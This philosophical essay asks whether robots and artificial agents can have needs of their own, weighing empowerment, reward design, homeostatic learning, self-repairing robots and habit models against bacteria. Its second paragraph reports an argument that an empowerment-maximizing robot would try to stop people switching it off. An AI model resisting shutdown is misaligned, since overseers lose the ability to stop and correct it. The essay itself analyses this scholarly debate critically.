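But empowerment does not make an agent precarious, as Guckelsberger and Salge acknowledge. The danger has to come from a designer or from the agent's dependence on its environment. If the robot on the grid has a power supply that never fails and parts that never wear out, it can stand on open floor forever with 2.3 bits of empowerment. Its empowerment stays above zero even though it produces and maintains nothing, so positive empowerment can't be enough for organizational closure. Guckelsberger and Salge also leave open whether such an agent would maintain a boundary of its own, as autopoiesis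 requires.

Switching a robot off is another difficult case, because its empowerment falls to zero while the robot stays intact. Guckelsberger and Salge call this death, in the sense that the robot cannot recover without help. They infer that a robot that maintained its empowerment would try to stop people from switching it off. They reply to the objection that the robot is still intact by saying it would eventually decay if nobody turned it back on, but so would a parked car. So a robot could resist being switched off to preserve its empowerment without its existence being at stake in Jonas's sense.

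They also disagree with Froese and Ziemke about the principles themselves. They think the two are hard to separate, because an agent that maintains itself must already have some implicit standard for doing so. They also doubt that adaptivity is strictly necessary for sense-making. Their example is an agent crossing a narrow bridge in a strong wind. The agent is either unharmed on the bridge or has fallen and can't act, with no damaged states in between, but it can still treat the edge as worse than the middle because the wind is more likely to blow it off there. The example shows that an agent can distinguish degrees of danger even if it can't survive any damage. But an agent that moves away from the edge for this reason is regulating its relation to its environment according to where its current situation is likely to lead, which is most of what Di Paolo meant by adaptivity.

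Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025), in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, try to give artificial agents the danger they lack. They use reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. When an ordinary agent "dies" in a simulation, the program resets it. The paper proposes agents that are never reset, and whose sensors, motors and decision-making are parts of the environment that can be damaged. Christov-Moore and colleagues expect such agents to maximize their long-term empowerment, and to look after others on whom their own future options depend.

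Christov-Moore and colleagues have outlined this framework but have not built the agents, and two of its steps need more support. Mortality alone does not give an agent a drive to survive, since an agent without the drive would simply perish. Selection or a designer has to provide that drive. Care for others would also follow only where agents depend on one another. The researchers recognize that an agent can gain options by restricting another's, though they think this often backfires over a long enough period.

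They point out that an agent that maximizes empowerment over a few steps will generally act differently from one that looks far ahead. A robot at a crossroads has more options for its next move than one at a charger in a dead end, but the robot at the charger may have more over the next thousand moves. In an engineered agent, somebody normally decides how far ahead to look.

### Who sets the reward?

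Rafiee and Sutton (2026), in *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, revisit whose standards an artificial agent follows. They think reinforcement learning, which Sutton helped found, is closer to enactivism than most of AI is. They separate two questions that people often conflate: whether an agent evaluates its own behaviour, and whether the criteria for success come from the agent.

In supervised learning, where a system learns from examples that people have labelled, neither is the case. A thermostat or an autopilot tracks how far it is from a target, but somebody else chose the target. A reinforcement learner can do more, because it evaluates actions by their consequences. A delivery robot might learn to break off a delivery and recharge, giving up some reward now for more later, whereas a thermostat only registers the present gap. But the designer still writes the reward function.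 If Parisi had made high values of the "thirst" input reduce the robot's reward, the robot could have learned to keep that input low, but the objection to value systems would still apply.

Rafiee and Sutton group large language models with supervised learning because these models learn to imitate human text and need outside signals to evaluate what they produce. This describes their initial training, but developers now commonly train them further by reinforcement learning, so they belong at least partly with the reinforcement learners on the question of self-evaluation. The criteria still come from the developers, who choose those rewards too.

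Some methods reduce the designer's role by rewarding an agent for getting better at predicting or controlling its surroundings, or by letting it adopt results it happened to achieve as new goals. Rafiee and Sutton see these as steps towards standards that are less rigidly fixed in advance, but they conclude that full autonomy in the enactive sense "remains unrealized". *Interoceptive machine framework* (2026) also describes most artificial systems as following objectives defined from outside, so the gap Froese and Ziemke described remains seventeen years after they published their principles.

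Rafiee and Sutton also suggest that self-maintenance in an artificial agent could mean maintaining its battery state, hardware integrity or learned competence. Under the autonomy principle, battery state would not be enough, because a robot with a flat battery is still the same robot. Hardware would qualify if the robot's own activity kept replacing parts that would otherwise wear out. Learned competence is harder to classify. A skill that fades without practice lasts only as long as the agent keeps using it, but an engineer can preserve a trained network by saving a copy.

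## Do robots that regulate, feed or rebuild themselves have needs of their own?

Since the 1940s, engineers have built machines that keep an internal quantity within limits, and some later machines run on food or replace their own parts. Bacteria do all three, and enactivists hold that bacteria have needs. We can judge how closely a machine resembles a bacterium by asking what the machine maintains, who sets the limits, what it loses if it fails, and whether it makes its own parts.

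### Ashby's homeostat

Ashby finished his homeostat in March 1948 at Barnwood House Hospital in Gloucester, using four bomb-control units from the Royal Air Force. Each unit carried a magnet that could swing to either side of a central position. Currents from all four units moved each magnet, so a push on one disturbed the others. The connections didn't change while the magnets stayed near the centre. When a magnet swung past a critical point, a switch changed how its unit responded to the currents. The switching continued until it happened to produce an arrangement in which the magnets settled near the centre again.

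Ashby called such a system ultrastable, and in *Design for a Brain* (1952) he used it to explain how animals learn by trial and error. By his definition of trial and error, an animal tries something new only while something irritates it. Each trial differs from the last but is no better chosen, and the animal stops at the first one that brings relief.

Ashby also trained the machine. With three units connected, he pushed the first magnet and watched whether the second moved the opposite way. Whenever it didn't, he "punished" the machine by forcing the third magnet past its critical point. After two wrong responses, the second magnet moved as he wanted on the third, fourth and fifth tests. Ashby noted that punishment, described in this way, just means that some of the machine's arrangements are unstable.

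He then showed how easily someone can change such a machine's goal. Suppose a machine settles only when its own variables lie between 0 and 10, and an outside quantity *a* reaches it through a converter that sends the signal 5*a* − 20. The signal lies between 0 and 10 only if *a* lies between 4 and 6, so the machine will hold *a* close to 5. If someone changes the converter to send 5*a* + 5, the machine will hold *a* close to 0, although the machine itself is unchanged. Similarly, a machine that moves towards light will head for red places if its receptor has a red filter, and for green places if the filter is green.

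Ashby suggested that a sex hormone in the blood switches a mammal from one goal to another, much as something outside a machine's controller can change the machine's goal. If so, the fact that a machine's goal can be changed this way doesn't show that the machine lacks needs.

The more important difference is that going too far past its critical points kills an animal but did not harm the homeostat, whose magnets only reached the end of their travel. Ashby argued that an animal's critical points must lie between its normal state and the limits of survival, so that its behaviour changes before it dies. He thought natural selection could have put them there, because a mutation that made an animal change its behaviour in time would help it survive.

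### Neurons that rewire themselves

Di Paolo put a similar mechanism into a simulated robot that had to find lights. As Froese and Ziemke describe the experiment, the lights appeared one at a time in different places, and the robot had to approach each one before it vanished. Each neuron in the robot's controller had a range of acceptable firing rates. If a neuron fired too fast or too slowly, a rule changed the strengths of its incoming connections until its rate returned to the range. Di Paolo used artificial evolution to select robots that approached the lights and also kept their neurons within range.

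He then swapped the robots' left and right light sensors, which had never happened during their evolution. People who wear goggles that distort their vision eventually adapt to them, and some of the robots adapted too:

1. With its sensors swapped, the robot moved away from the lights.
2. This drove the firing rates of its neurons out of range.
3. The rule changed the connections, and went on changing them while the rates were out of range.
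4. The rates returned to their range once the robot was approaching the lights again, and the changes stopped.

The same mechanism let the robots cope with several other disruptions they had never encountered. They had no instructions for dealing with swapped sensors, so an observer might be tempted to say that they wanted to get back to the light.

Froese and Ziemke explain why this would be a mistake. A moderate firing rate doesn't require the robot to be near a light. Evolution happened to link the two in the robots that recovered. Another robot's neurons could return to their range while it kept avoiding lights, and by that measure it would have succeeded. Froese and Ziemke think designers can reduce this problem but can't eliminate it as long as the range comes from outside the robot.

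Ashby had met the same gap when he tried to explain the results of eye surgery on monkeys. A physiologist named Marina had swapped two of the muscles that turn a monkey's eye, so that the one that used to turn it outwards now turned it inwards. After the wound healed, the monkey's eyes still moved together. To explain this by ultrastability, Ashby had to assume that losing binocular vision would disturb the brain enough to trigger changes in it.

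In an animal there is at least a reason for some such link. If a monkey's movements never brought it food, it would starve and its neurons would die too. The simulated robot's neurons can keep firing at a healthy rate even if it never reaches a light. Still, the link in animals is probably loose as well. Froese and Ziemke cite an argument by Barandiaran and Moreno that a regulating mechanism must be partly separate from metabolism to distinguish harmful tendencies and act on them. Partial separation between regulation and survival is therefore normal, but in the robot the separation is complete because it has no survival for the neurons to support.

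Di Paolo (2010), in *Robotics Inspired in the Organism*, returned to these models and asked whether habits could be autonomous identities. If they could, the behaviour of a robot with no metabolism might still have a standard of its own.

### Needs as set points

Engineers can also write needs directly into what a machine learns to pursue. *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2014) developed the method as a theory of animal learning. Theories of bodily regulation explained why a hungry animal eats but not how it learns complicated ways of getting food, while reinforcement learning explained the learning but took the rewards for granted. Keramati and Gutkin connected the two by defining reward in terms of the state of the body.

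Let *hᵢ* be the level of some bodily quantity, such as glucose or temperature, and let *sᵢ* be its set point, the ideal level. The drive *D* is the overall distance from the set points:

*D* = (Σ |*sᵢ* − *hᵢ*|ⁿ)^(1/*m*),

where *n* and *m* are adjustable numbers. The reward for an outcome is the drive before it minus the drive after it. With a single quantity, and with *n* and *m* both equal to 1, the drive is simply |*s* − *h*|. Suppose the level rises from 30 to 40:

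- If the set point is 50, the drive falls from 20 to 10 and the reward is +10.
- If the set point is 30, the drive rises from 0 to 10 and the reward is −10.

Keramati and Gutkin recommend values with *n* greater than *m* and *m* greater than 1, which make food worth more to a hungrier animal. If *n* is 4 and *m* is 2, the drive is the square of the distance from the set point. If the set point is 50, a rise from 30 to 40 gives a reward of 400 − 100 = 300, while a rise from 10 to 20 gives a reward of 1,600 − 900 = 700.

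They proved that an agent maximizing these rewards also minimizes its deviations from the set points over time, provided it values earlier rewards more than later ones. To see why the condition matters, suppose the set point is 50, the level starts at 30, and the drive is again the plain distance. One agent goes straight to 50 and stays there, earning 20, 0 and 0 over three steps. Another drops to 10, stays there for a step, then rises to 50, earning −20, 0 and 40. Both earn 20 in total, although a level of 10 might have killed an animal. If each step of delay reduces a reward's value by a tenth, the direct route is still worth 20, but the detour is worth only −20 + 0.81 × 40 = 12.4.

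An agent of this kind can also act before anything has gone wrong, which a simple thermostat can't do. Keramati and Gutkin simulated an experiment in which animals received a daily cue followed by an alcohol injection that lowered their body temperature. Over eight days the drop disappeared. When the experimenters gave the cue without the alcohol on the ninth day, the animals' temperature rose above normal because they had learned to warm up in advance. The simulated agent learned the same response, because warming up beforehand reduced its later deviation from the set point.

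Researchers have since extended the method. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025) mentions a version in which several learners, each responsible for one need, compete to choose the agent's next action. It also mentions research that uses homeostasis to produce robot behaviour.

The agent's "need" still depends on a number in the program, however sophisticated its learning. If a programmer changes the set point from 50 to 30, the agent will learn to avoid levels it used to pursue, and it will be no worse off. An animal's set points can also shift, as when a fever raises the temperature its body maintains. But no shift could make a body temperature of 60 °C good for a human being, because the proteins that carry out the regulation would fail.

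*Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025) argues that the parameters in such models are not arbitrary, because they are fundamental to the agent's viability and functioning. This is true of animals, but it is true of an artificial agent only if the quantity it regulates affects what it can do, and Keramati and Gutkin's equations don't guarantee that.

A 2026 review, the *Interoceptive machine framework*, proposes combining regulation of this kind with ordinary tasks. Interoception is the sensing of conditions inside the body. The review requires an agent with artificial interoception to track its own state, keep that state within bounds, adjust its learning or decisions to how uncertain it is, and change its subgoals when its state deteriorates. A temperature reading that an engineer only logs would not qualify, because it would not affect what the machine does.

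In the simplest version of the framework, the agent's reward is

*r* = *r*(task) − λ*c*,

where *c* measures how far its internal variables have strayed from their preferred ranges and λ is the weight the designer gives to this cost. Suppose that a delivery earns 10 points and straining a motor costs 4. With λ at 1 the delivery is worth 6 points, and with λ at 3 it is worth −2, so the designer's choice of weight decides whether the robot should spare its motor.

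The review suggests that this arrangement may prevent success at a task from making up for severe internal damage. If the weight is fixed and the cost is limited, however, a large enough task reward will always outweigh the damage. To prevent this, the designer would need to make the cost grow without limit near the danger point or forbid certain states altogether. The review states that such machines lack existential concern and does not claim that they have needs of their own. It uses "meaning" only for engineered forms of relevance.

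### Bodies that can be damaged

The neuroscientists Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio proposed in 2019 that engineers should build robots whose own survival is at stake. They noted that AI researchers usually define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, but don't ask whose goals those are. An organism's overriding goal is to stay alive, and Damasio has long argued that it learns through feelings how well it is doing this. Man and Damasio therefore suggested building robots from soft materials with sensors throughout. Such a body would be easier to damage than a metal one, and it could detect pressure, stretching or tears anywhere. The robot could combine these signals into a representation of its own condition and use it to guide its behaviour. They thought this might amount to an equivalent of feeling, and might also help robots cope with unfamiliar surroundings.

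The best argument for the proposal is that it makes a robot's ability to regulate a quantity depend on that quantity. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, which draws on Man and Damasio, calls a body vulnerable if its condition affects its ability to look after that condition. Suppose that a robot's speed is proportional to its charge, and that it can reach its charger in 10 minutes when full. At half charge the trip would take 20 minutes, and at a tenth it would take 100, even ignoring the charge used on the way. If a programmer lowered the set point to a tenth of a full charge, the robot would no longer try to keep its charge above that level, but a low charge would still slow it down.

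In 2025, *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* applied the idea to simulated agents that receive information about their surroundings and their own internal state and, in one condition, about a partner's internal state. Christov-Moore and colleagues list ways of making an agent's abilities depend on its body. As its energy fell, its sensors could become less accurate, its movements could weaken or use more energy, and its learning could become less reliable. Thinking could also use energy and produce heat, so that an agent that was hot or low on energy could perform fewer computations at each step. Some changes would permanently reduce its ability to act or learn.

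Failure has more serious consequences in these designs than a flat battery has in a vacuum cleaner. But neither paper tests the soft physical body that Man and Damasio had in mind. A simulation can show whether vulnerable agents learn to behave more cautiously or cooperatively, but the programmer still has to write the rule that makes a damaged agent slower.

A physical robot would not need such a rule, because a torn silicone hand grips badly however the robot is programmed. But a soft robot can be vulnerable without being precarious in Di Paolo's sense. Left in a cupboard, it would stay much the same, as a wine glass would. A precarious robot would have skin that deteriorated unless the robot kept repairing it. A robot that healed its own skin would come closer to being precarious, especially if it also made the repair material.

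### EcoBot-II

EcoBot-II runs on microbes inside it that digest unrefined biomass and die without food. Its designers, Chris Melhuish and his colleagues, set two conditions for a robot to be energetically autonomous. The robot must get new energy only through its own interaction with its environment, and its tasks must require more energy in total than it had at the start.

Froese and Ziemke ask whether a robot that met these conditions would have a metabolism as living things do, or would be more like a robot that finds a wall socket. They grant that EcoBot-II is slightly more precarious than an ordinary robot because it depends on living microbes. But they conclude that its need to maintain its energy still comes from outside, because the robot's own activity does not constitute that need. They agree with Melhuish and his colleagues that EcoBot-II is a symbiosis between microbes and a robot.

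On the enactivist account, the microbes have needs and the robot carries them around. This seems right, and it explains why the robot can appear to have needs of its own. If the microbes starve, they die, but the wheels and circuits remain intact and will work again with a fresh culture. Aphids also depend on bacteria that live inside them, but an aphid that loses its bacteria grows poorly and usually can't reproduce.

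Froese and Ziemke's candidate for an autonomous system is instead the loop in which a robot forages for food for its microbes and the microbes power the robot. They suggest that engineers could enrich this loop by letting the robot's controller and the state of the microbes affect each other.

The description that makes the foraging loop autonomous also fits a robot vacuum cleaner and its dock. Driving to the dock keeps the battery charged, and the charge makes the next drive possible. If the cleaner gets stuck under a sofa, both processes stop. Froese and Ziemke have no test for recognizing an autonomous system in a robot's behaviour, so it is hard to say that the foraging loop needs food in any stronger sense than the docking loop needs electricity. Each of the microbes would need food with or without the robot, even though their presence makes the foraging loop seem more alive.

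### Robots that take parts from other robots

EcoBot-II takes in energy but none of the material it is made of. In *Robot Metabolism* (2024), Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues, mostly at Columbia University, describe robots that grow and repair themselves by taking in parts. For a process to count as robot metabolism, they require that the robot grow on its own or with help only from robots made of the same components. It must also take in nothing but energy, robots and robot parts.

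Their robots consist of bars called Truss Links. Each weighs 280 grams and can extend from 28 to 43 centimetres. It has two motors, a small computer, two removable batteries, and a magnet at each end that turns freely, so that it can attach to other bars from many angles. A single bar can only crawl forwards and backwards. The main experiment began with seven bars:

1. Three bars joined to form a triangle, and another three formed a three-pointed star.
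2. The triangle joined up with the star to make a flat diamond with a tail.
3. The diamond crawled off a ledge and folded against an obstacle to become a tetrahedron, a pyramid with four triangular faces.
4. The tetrahedron picked up the seventh bar and used it as a walking stick. This made it more than 66 per cent faster down a 10-degree slope.

Wyder and colleagues also tested two kinds of repair. In one test, they let robots crawl off a 30-centimetre drop so that the bars separated on landing. A triangle, a star and a diamond each regained their shape in at least one attempt, but other attempts failed, sometimes because bars rolled away. In the other test, a tetrahedron replaced its walking stick. It attached itself to a spare bar, dropped the old one, toppled twice to get into position and picked up the replacement.

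In every physical experiment, a person controlled the robots from a keyboard, either commanding individual bars or starting prewritten movement scripts that did not adjust to what happened. Over 37 attempts to fold the diamond into a tetrahedron, people also moved the obstacle and flattened the carpet while the operator learned to control the robot. The first success came on the sixth attempt after the last of these changes. In another experiment, one robot lifted others upright to help them become tetrahedra. The team tried various arrangements over 61 trials, and the final arrangement produced three tetrahedra in ten attempts.

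Wyder and colleagues ran 2,000 simulations of 20 minutes each, in which the bars moved at random, to see what would form without an operator. The diamond with a tail formed in 44.3 per cent of them, helped by starting positions that favoured it, but no tetrahedron formed. They argue that one would have appeared with enough further runs, and that the bars could therefore "grow" even by moving at random. This is probably true, since the operator had shown that some sequence of commands produces a tetrahedron. But we can't tell from this how long it would take, and growth by chance would not show that the robot regulated anything.

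People also made the parts. The bars use off-the-shelf motors and 3D-printed shells, and the materials for each cost more than $200.

This table compares the machines with a bacterium:

| System | What does it maintain? | Who or what sets the limits? | What does it lose on failure? | Does it make its own parts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ashby's homeostat | The positions of its magnets | Ashby | Stability; the machine stays intact | No |
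| Di Paolo's light-seeking robot | The firing rates of its neurons | Di Paolo, with the help of artificial evolution | Its ability to find lights | No, it only changes connections |
| Homeostatic learning agent | Closeness to its set points | The programmer | Reward | No |
| Man and Damasio's soft robot (proposed) | The condition of its body | Partly its materials, partly its designer | Some ability to act, perhaps permanently | No |
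| EcoBot-II | Its electricity supply | The designers, though the microbes have limits of their own | The microbes; the robot stays intact | No, though the microbes make theirs |
| Truss Link robot | Its shape and working bars | The programmers and the operator | Its shape; the bars may stay intact | No, it joins bars that people made |
| Bacterium | Its own organization | Its own organization | Its existence | Yes, nearly all of them |

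Wyder and colleagues compare their bars with amino acids, the roughly twenty building blocks of proteins. Humans can't make nine of the amino acids they need and have to get them from food, so taking in ready-made components can't be enough to rule out a robot having needs of its own. But a human body also builds those amino acids into enzymes and muscle, and replaces these as they wear out. A Truss Link robot can rearrange its bars but can't make or repair them. If a motor wears out, the robot can only discard the bar, so it depends on people for new ones.

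These robots are more fragile than the other machines in one respect. Wyder and colleagues programmed each bar to pull in its magnets and let go when its battery runs low, so a robot left to itself would eventually fall apart, whereas a vacuum cleaner with a flat battery keeps its shape. The connectors don't pass electricity between bars, so the robot would have to keep replacing its bars with charged ones to stay in one piece.

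This resembles the way a cell has to keep replacing its material, but here the decay comes from an instruction. Without that instruction, the permanent magnets would keep holding an idle robot together. The robot also could not have searched for charged bars by itself, because the bars could measure their own battery voltage and length but had no sensors to detect anything around them.

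## Can patterns of action have their own norms without metabolism?

Kiverstein and colleagues mention smoking and morning coffee as patterns of behaviour that sustain themselves without helping the body, and sometimes while harming it. Someone who smokes after breakfast every day, for example, may find the habit hard to break. If such a pattern has a standard of its own, that standard is not simply the body's need to survive. A robot that could never make its own parts might then have such a standard too.

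In 2003, Di Paolo suggested that engineers could create artificial agents by giving robots habits instead of life, and with them what he called "a *way of life*". He later developed the idea with Thomas Buhrmann and Xabier Barandiaran in *Sensorimotor Life* (2017).

### Habits that keep themselves going

On this account, a habit involves processes in the brain, the muscles and the surroundings that stay stable only if the habit is performed. Each cigarette strengthens the connections in the brain that make the next one likely, and a smoker keeps a lighter in a pocket and an ashtray on the table. If the person stops smoking for long enough, the connections weaken and they put the ashtray away. The habit is precarious because it lasts only as long as somebody keeps enacting it.

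Habits can also support one another. Suppose a woman walks to a café every morning, drinks coffee there and smokes on the way home. If the café closes, she may lose all three habits. A network of this kind could be precarious as a whole, and something could be good or bad for it without affecting any one habit directly. Di Paolo, Buhrmann and Barandiaran hold that situations become meaningful partly through what they contribute to the "stability and coherence of a sensorimotor repertoire", not only to survival. Sensorimotor autonomy is an agent's capacity to sustain and regulate the structures that produce its behaviour.

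### A robot that wears paths

Egbert and Barandiaran (2014), in *Modeling habits as self-sustaining patterns of sensorimotor behavior*, simulated a robot whose habits form like footpaths across a field. Walking on a path wears down the grass, which makes the next walker more likely to take it, but the grass grows back if people stop using it. The robot's paths run through an abstract space in which each point is one combination of sensor readings and motor speeds. This space has four dimensions because the robot has two light sensors and two wheels.

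The program works as follows:

1. As the robot moves, the program stores "nodes". Each node records a combination of readings and speeds, and how they were changing at that moment.
2. When the robot returns to a similar combination, the nearby nodes make its motors change as they did before. They also pull the robot back towards the familiar path if it has strayed.
3. Each node has a weight *w*, which starts at zero and determines how strongly the node influences the motors. It changes at the rate

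d*w*/d*t* = −1 + 10*c*,

where *c* is the node's closeness to the robot's present state. It is 1 when they coincide and almost 0 when they are far apart.

A node therefore gains 9 units of weight per unit of time while the robot is exactly on it, and loses 1 while the robot is far away. The robot has to spend about a tenth of its time at the node to keep the node's weight steady. After 1,000 time units without a visit, a new node has only about 15 per cent of its original influence.

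In one experiment, a separate controller drove the robot towards a light for 100 time units, and then the nodes took over. The program moved the robot to a random place every 50 time units, but the robot kept heading for the light. If the controller had made it wiggle on the way, it kept wiggling. The behaviour lasted longer than the nodes could have steered the robot without reinforcement, so it was maintaining the nodes that produced it.

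In another experiment, Egbert and Barandiaran gave an untrained robot 5,000 randomly generated nodes and watched what it did. It fell into several repeated patterns, including a path around the light in the shape of a square with rounded corners. Other robots developed habits that kept them away from the light. Some habits also led to their own breakdown. For example, one robot turned in tight loops that drifted towards the light, until it reached a region where other nodes took control.

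A follow-up, *Using enactive robotics to think outside of the problem-solving box* (2022), used a robot that moves at random whenever its situation is unfamiliar. In one run, chosen from ten because it showed a wide variety of habits, a robot with light sensors developed seven distinct patterns. One of them appeared at about time 250, lapsed, and returned at about time 1,250. Some of the other robots quickly settled into a single pattern. The paper contrasts these robots with a self-driving car that takes a passenger to dinner. The car solves the passenger's problem, whereas a habit has a problem of its own, because it must be enacted to persist.

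### The death of a habit

Egbert and Barandiaran warn against equating a habit with its nodes, because the habit also includes the repeated movement. It dies when the nodes can no longer bring about the movements that would renew them. This could happen if somebody removes the light or another habit keeps the robot elsewhere. A habit can survive a pause, as the pattern that returned after about 1,000 time units did.

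When a habit dies depends on how the programmers wrote the model. In the 2014 version, a node's influence shrinks but never reaches zero. The program also averages over the nodes near the robot's present state, so even very faded nodes would still steer the robot if there were no stronger ones nearby. A habit therefore dies only when something else replaces it. In the 2022 version, a node has no influence once its weight reaches zero.

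The programmers also fixed the rate of decay. If they had used 0 instead of −1, the paths would never have faded, and the robot could have kept circling the light without its habit depending on the circling. This seems similar to the instruction that makes Truss Link robots fall apart when their batteries run low, though a bacterium doesn't set how fast its enzymes break down either. The programmers made repetition necessary for any pattern to last, but they did not decide which pattern it would be. By contrast, the programmer of a homeostatic learning agent specifies the level that the agent will seek.

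A more serious difficulty is that a habit in the 2014 model does nothing to counter its own decay. An animal gets hungrier the longer it goes without food, whereas a habit's pull on the robot gets weaker the longer the robot neglects it. The attraction towards familiar paths corrects small disturbances, which is a kind of robustness, but it doesn't respond to the fading of a path. Egbert and Barandiaran suggest that some habits might be adaptive in their own right, but they left this for later work. The model represents precariousness much better than it represents Di Paolo's adaptivity.

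### Staying within expected bounds

Kiverstein and colleagues looked for a general mathematical description of sensorimotor autonomy in neuroscientist Karl Friston's free energy principle. The principle starts from the idea that anything that persists must keep returning to a limited range of states. Fish, for example, are nearly always in water. A persisting system therefore acts as if to keep its states within the bounds expected for its kind.

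"Surprise" here means improbability, not a feeling. If a sensory state *s* has probability *p*(*s*), its surprise is −log₂ *p*(*s*). A state that the system is in half the time has a surprise of 1 bit, and a state that it is in once in 1,024 times has a surprise of 10 bits. A system can't work this out directly, because it would have to consider every possible cause of what it senses. But it can reduce another quantity, the free energy *F*, which is never smaller than the surprise:

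*F* ≥ −log₂ *p*(*s*).

By keeping *F* low, the system keeps its surprise low too.

Kiverstein and colleagues admit that this description fits far too many things. Two pendulums hanging from the same beam can start to swing in step, and one can describe each as reducing its free energy by "inferring" the other's motion. They therefore reserve the term "adaptive active inference" for systems that compare possible sequences of actions and choose the one with the lowest expected free energy. Such a system must balance getting what it prefers against exploring to learn more. Their example is a simulation by Tschantz and colleagues in which an artificial bacterium learned when to swim straight and when to tumble.

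One proposal represents closure by drawing a statistical boundary, called a Markov blanket, around each process in a network. The blanket consists of the states through which the process and its surroundings affect each other. One process enables another if its actions keep the other's inputs within the range the other needs. Two processes that enable each other sustain each other, much as the robot's nodes and movements do.

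Kiverstein and colleagues make this case only informally and leave formal models to future research. The simulated bacterium doesn't provide one, because they don't explain its preference for rising concentrations of food by what keeps the bacterium, or its pattern of swimming, in existence. The simulation therefore illustrates regulation better than it illustrates a self-sustaining habit.

### Why history is a problem

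Di Paolo, Thompson and Beer (2022), in *Laying down a forking path*, argue that the free energy principle, as currently formulated, conflicts with enactivism. It assumes that a system settles into a steady state, in which the system keeps changing but the probability of finding it in any given state stays the same. The history of such a system eventually stops affecting it, whereas a habit is a product of history. Learning to drive, for example, changes what a person is able to do, rather than just moving them to another state within a fixed set. Di Paolo and colleagues think the same is true of adaptivity. To avert a danger, an organism has to alter the conditions that were leading it towards its limits, and the old description of its possibilities may then no longer apply.

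Di Paolo and colleagues also deny that a Markov blanket can substitute for closure. A blanket specifies which variables are statistically independent of which others, whereas closure concerns which processes keep which others going. A cell's membrane is one of the processes in the closed network rather than an edge around it. They don't claim to have proved that the two theories are incompatible.

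Kiverstein and colleagues reply that an agent balancing exploration against getting what it prefers will keep moving between temporary patterns without settling into any. They regard the steady state as a deliberate idealization of a system's average behaviour over a long time. They give a similar answer to Aguilera and colleagues, who found that in a class of simple systems the mathematics works only if agent and environment influence each other symmetrically. An agent in the enactive sense has to regulate that relation, so the influence can't be symmetrical.

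This idealization may well be good enough for predicting behaviour, but it is less suited to explaining where a norm comes from. As Di Paolo and colleagues point out, free energy need not fall while a system is passing from one regime to another, so the principle doesn't explain what would make such a change good or bad. For example, once Egbert and Barandiaran's robot has settled into circling the light, one can say that it stays within its expected states. But one could have said the same if it had settled into avoiding the light, and the description doesn't explain why one habit survived and another died out.

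### Bodies that fall apart

The philosopher Kathryn Nave goes further, arguing in the Edinburgh doctoral thesis *Every body's gotta eat* (2022) that an organism has no fixed set of states to stay within. The free energy principle treats a thing as a collection of unchanging parts that follow unchanging rules, but an organism replaces its parts and depends on changes in what it can do that nobody could list beforehand. Nave extended the criticism in the book *A Drive to Survive* (2025).

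Nave's example of a machine that merely keeps itself stable is the control centre of Britain's electricity grid, which holds the voltage at 400 kilovolts by matching supply to demand. The centre itself runs on electricity, so if it failed to do this, it would stop once its backup generators ran out. In a weak sense, its activity depends on its own success. But like a thermostat, it would stay intact and work again when the power returned, whereas a bacterium also depends on its activity to stay in existence.

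This argument also counts against other enactivists. Nave thinks closure among precarious processes is too weak a definition of autonomy, because it leaves out how an organism's structure and activity depend on each other. Nave prefers "closure of constraints", an idea from the theoretical biologists Maël Montévil, Alvaro Moreno and Matteo Mossio. A constraint is a structure that channels a process without being used up by it, as an enzyme channels a reaction. An organism has to keep finding energy to rebuild its constraints, which would otherwise disintegrate beyond repair.

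A robot's habit partly meets this standard. Its nodes channel the robot's movements, and those movements renew the nodes, which would otherwise disappear. In that respect, the habit resembles a bacterium more than the control centre does. But the robot's wheels, sensors and circuits also channel its movements, and the habit does not rebuild those parts.

### Whose norm would it be?

A habit arguably has its own norm because its standard comes from the pattern itself. Nobody programmed the robot to trace a rounded square, but once it was doing so, removing the light would have been bad for that pattern, whatever the programmers wanted. It also seems not to matter who looks after the body, since a patient who depends on dialysis and on nurses for food still has habits and cares about keeping them. If closure and precariousness are enough to give a bacterium a norm, enactivists need a reason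 to deny one to a habit that has both.

Di Paolo's requirement of adaptivity is such a reason against the existing models, though not against every possible one. The comparison with the patient is also weaker than it looks, because the patient's cells still work and the patient presumably cares about the habits as a living person with feelings. The patient's case doesn't show that a habit would matter to a machine that had only habits.

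What maintains a habit can also differ from what maintains the robot. A robot that circled a light until its battery was flat would be maintaining the habit but harming itself, like the smoker. Enactivists can address this by identifying the agent with its whole network of habits, which *Using enactive robotics to think outside of the problem-solving box* describes as a kind of "sensorimotor self". But the simulations show several habits in one robot, not yet a network of habits that sustain one another. Egbert and Barandiaran leave open whether a single habit is enough for autonomy.

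The follow-up paper concedes that even if somebody built the robot, its body would not be at stake. Only the fading link between sensing and moving would be, and in an ordinary robot that link would be at risk only while the program was running. If the battery went flat, the program would stop subtracting weight from the nodes, and a habit saved in permanent memory would be unchanged when the power came back. The habit therefore would not give the robot a need for electricity.

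An engineer could change this by storing the paths in a material that physically fades, so that a long power cut would destroy them. The engineer could also make the pull of a neglected habit grow as its path faded, and arrange the robot's surroundings so that its habits came to depend on one another. Such a robot could meet Di Paolo's conditions even if mechanics replaced its wheels. Nave could still object that the wheels and circuits would last without any of this activity. If the robot did have needs, it would need chances to keep acting on its habits, and it would need power and repairs only for that purpose.

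## Can a program produce itself, or only model self-production?

The habits of simulated robots exist only in a computer's memory, and so do the simulated cells that researchers have used to study autopoiesis since 1974. Someone who asks whether such a cell really produces itself may be asking whether its parts make one another under the rules of the simulated world, whether anything physical would fall apart if the cell stopped maintaining itself, or whether anything matters to the cell. These questions can have different answers, and much of the disagreement comes from treating an answer to one as an answer to another.

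### A membrane on a grid

*Autopoiesis* (Varela, Maturana and Uribe, 1974) presents a computer model of a minimal case that satisfies the conditions for autopoietic organization. This description leaves open whether the program contains an autopoietic system or only represents one.

Three kinds of particle move about on a two-dimensional grid. Substrate particles are the raw material, link particles are the pieces of the membrane, and a catalyst turns substrate into links. *Selectively advantageous instability in biotic and pre-biotic systems* summarizes the rules, which are roughly these:

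1. **Production.** Two substrate particles near the catalyst combine into one link.
2. **Bonding.** Links join up into chains.
3. **Decay.** A link breaks up into two substrate particles.
4. **Movement.** Substrate can pass through a chain, but the catalyst can't, and neither can other links.

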